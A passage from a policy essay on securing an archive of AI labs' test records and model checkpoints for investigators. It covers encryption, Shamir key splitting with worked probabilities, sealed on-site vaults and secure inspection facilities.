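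Abelson and colleagues also doubt that governments could agree on who would hold the keys to a worldwide messaging service. They accept that many companies already escrow the keys to their own stored data, and that this works "tolerably well" in a single jurisdiction. An archive of American labs' records would be closer to this single-jurisdiction case, at least until other governments demanded copies.

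### Encrypting records before deposit

If a lab encrypts its records before sending them, someone who breaks into the custodian's storage gets only scrambled files. The lab could use a different key for each model and month, so investigators could open the records of one incident without exposing the rest.

But the custodian could no longer check what it had received, and might end up with an unusable copy, as prosecutors did in the Theranos case. The auditor who certifies the deposit would therefore have to decrypt a sample the same day, on a machine with no network connection.

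The encryption also has to last for the ten years that the custodian keeps some of the records. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned on December 2 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. If they copied the archive in its first year, strengthening the encryption in the fifth year would not protect that copy. The archive should therefore use post-quantum cryptography from the start. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found do not affect the US post-quantum standards, but the attack on HAWK shows that newer methods can fail too. The custodian should keep the most dangerous files on storage with no network connection, so that nobody can collect them remotely.

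### Splitting a key among five holders

No single person or organisation should be able to decrypt the archive alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard way to split a key in 1979. With five holders, any three of whom can open the archive, it works like this:

1. The lab's software treats the key as a number. A real key can have 78 digits, but suppose it is 7. The software picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses all three to define a curve, y = 7 + 2x + 3x².
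2. It calculates y for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. It sends one point on the curve to each holder and deletes the key.
3. Any three holders can work out the curve, because only one curve of this kind passes through their three points. They then find its value at x = 0, which is the key. The first three holders would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7.

Two holders cannot work out the key, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their two points. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of the shares reveals nothing about the key. The method does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve, so a discovery like those announced in December could not break the split itself.

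Suppose thieves have a probability p of obtaining each share, and success with one holder makes success with another no more likely. Their chance of getting at least three of the five is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 5%, this comes to about 0.12%. The same formula gives the chance that holders lose too many shares to recover the key. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share, recovery fails about 0.9% of the time and succeeds about 99.1% of the time. Other arrangements do worse on at least one of the two measures:

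| Shares needed | Chance of unauthorised opening | Chance of successful recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 72.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |

Even experts lose keys. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, had to void its 2025 election because one of three trustees had lost a key and all three were needed to decrypt the result. NDTV reports that the association will now require only two of the three keys.

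With a three-of-five key split, the archive would add little to the existing risk of theft. Suppose thieves already have the encrypted files and have a 5% chance of stealing a model from the lab. An archive with one keyholder would raise their total chance of getting the model to 9.8%, while one with the split key would raise it to 5.1%.

### Why the holders might fail together

These percentages are illustrative and assume that the holders fail independently. In practice, all five might buy the same security device, run the same software or fall for the same deception. If there were also a 1% chance that one flaw exposed every share, the chance of an unauthorised opening would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. A 1% chance that one fault destroyed every share would reduce the chance of recovery only from 99.1% to 98.2%.

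Using different equipment at each holder would help, but a government could still order all the holders in its territory to hand over their shares. If three of the five holders were each in a different foreign country, no single government could force the archive open. But a US court would then need foreign help to open it after an accident.

The risk also grows over time. If the 5% is an annual risk and thieves keep whatever they steal, each share has a 40% chance of being stolen within ten years, and the thieves have a 32% chance of holding at least three. To reduce this risk, the holders can switch each year to a new curve that gives the same key and destroy their old shares. Thieves could not combine shares from different years, so their chance of getting the three they need over the decade would fall to about 1.2%.

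A lab should not hold a share of the key to its own records. If the lab were one of the five holders and refused to take part, investigators would need three of the other four, and the chance of recovery would fall to 94.8%. If a second holder also refused, the chance would fall to 72.9%.

### Keeping the models at the lab

The custodian could store only fingerprints of the models while the lab kept the files and regularly gave the custodian proofs of retrievability, which show that the files can still be recovered in full. Thieves would gain nothing by attacking the custodian, but nobody could replace a model that the lab lost.

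A sealed vault on the lab's premises would offer more protection. The custodian would own the machines and control the locks, cameras and tamper-evident seals. The lab could send files into the vault but could not read, change or delete them. International inspectors similarly use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material that stays at the operator's site. The models would never leave the premises, and a thief who broke into one vault would get only one lab's files.

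However, the lab would still control the building. It could cut the power, and a fire could destroy both the vault and the lab's own copies. Seals would reveal a break-in but wouldn't restore anything that was destroyed. A vault at an independent data centre would be better protected from the lab, but using one would mean moving the models. For most labs the on-site vault seems better, because stolen parameters can do more harm than missing ones, and investigators would still have the transcripts held elsewhere.

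A five-year retention rule could force a lab to preserve a model it considers too dangerous to keep. The vault should therefore store such a model offline, and a regulator should be able to approve its early destruction once any investigation is over.

### Inspection in a secure facility

Investigators can also leak what they read. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk for anyone with access to model parameters, training data or evaluation results. They recommend environments that block file exports, access that expires automatically, and logs of every session. They also suggest secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a computer.

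An archive could apply these ideas in a physical facility next to the vault. Investigators would run the model and read hazardous transcripts there, on machines with no internet connection, and take only notes when they left. If they had to work remotely, the custodian could limit the connection to one megabit a second. That is fast enough for text, but copying out two terabytes of parameters would take 185 days.

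Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls. This would be a bad arrangement for an investigation, because the lab could see from the session logs which records interested the investigators. The custodian should run the facility instead and check investigators' notes for hazardous details and trade secrets before the notes leave. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model the riskiest kind of access, so investigators who need to train a checkpoint, as Højmark and colleagues did, should use disposable copies inside the facility.

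### The least risky custody for each record

The table gives the least risky form of custody that would still let investigators do their work. An "encrypted deposit" is one whose key is split among five holders.

| Record | Main danger | Least risky useful custody |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and file counts | Competitors learn how many tests a lab runs | Public log |
| Ordinary test transcripts, scores and plans | Loss of trade secrets | Encrypted deposit with the custodian |
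| Transcripts with hazardous biological, cyber or cryptographic findings | Misuse by attackers | Offline storage in the on-site vault, with inspection only in the secure facility |
| Recent agent and network logs | Exposure of passwords and personal data | The custodian's fast system for 90 days, then an encrypted deposit |
| Tested and released models, and a few earlier checkpoints | Theft of a working model | On-site vault, with fingerprints outside |
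| All other checkpoints | Theft of a working model | Fingerprints only |
| Data manifest, training tasks and scoring code | A competitor rebuilds the model | Encrypted deposit, with inspection only in the secure facility |
| Training data | Breaches of privacy and copyright | The lab keeps it for a fixed period, with fingerprints in the manifest |
| Users' conversations | Breach of privacy | The lab keeps only those linked to an incident |
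| Release decisions, objections and signed reasons | Exposure of staff and business plans | Encrypted deposit, with any privileged papers under a separate seal |
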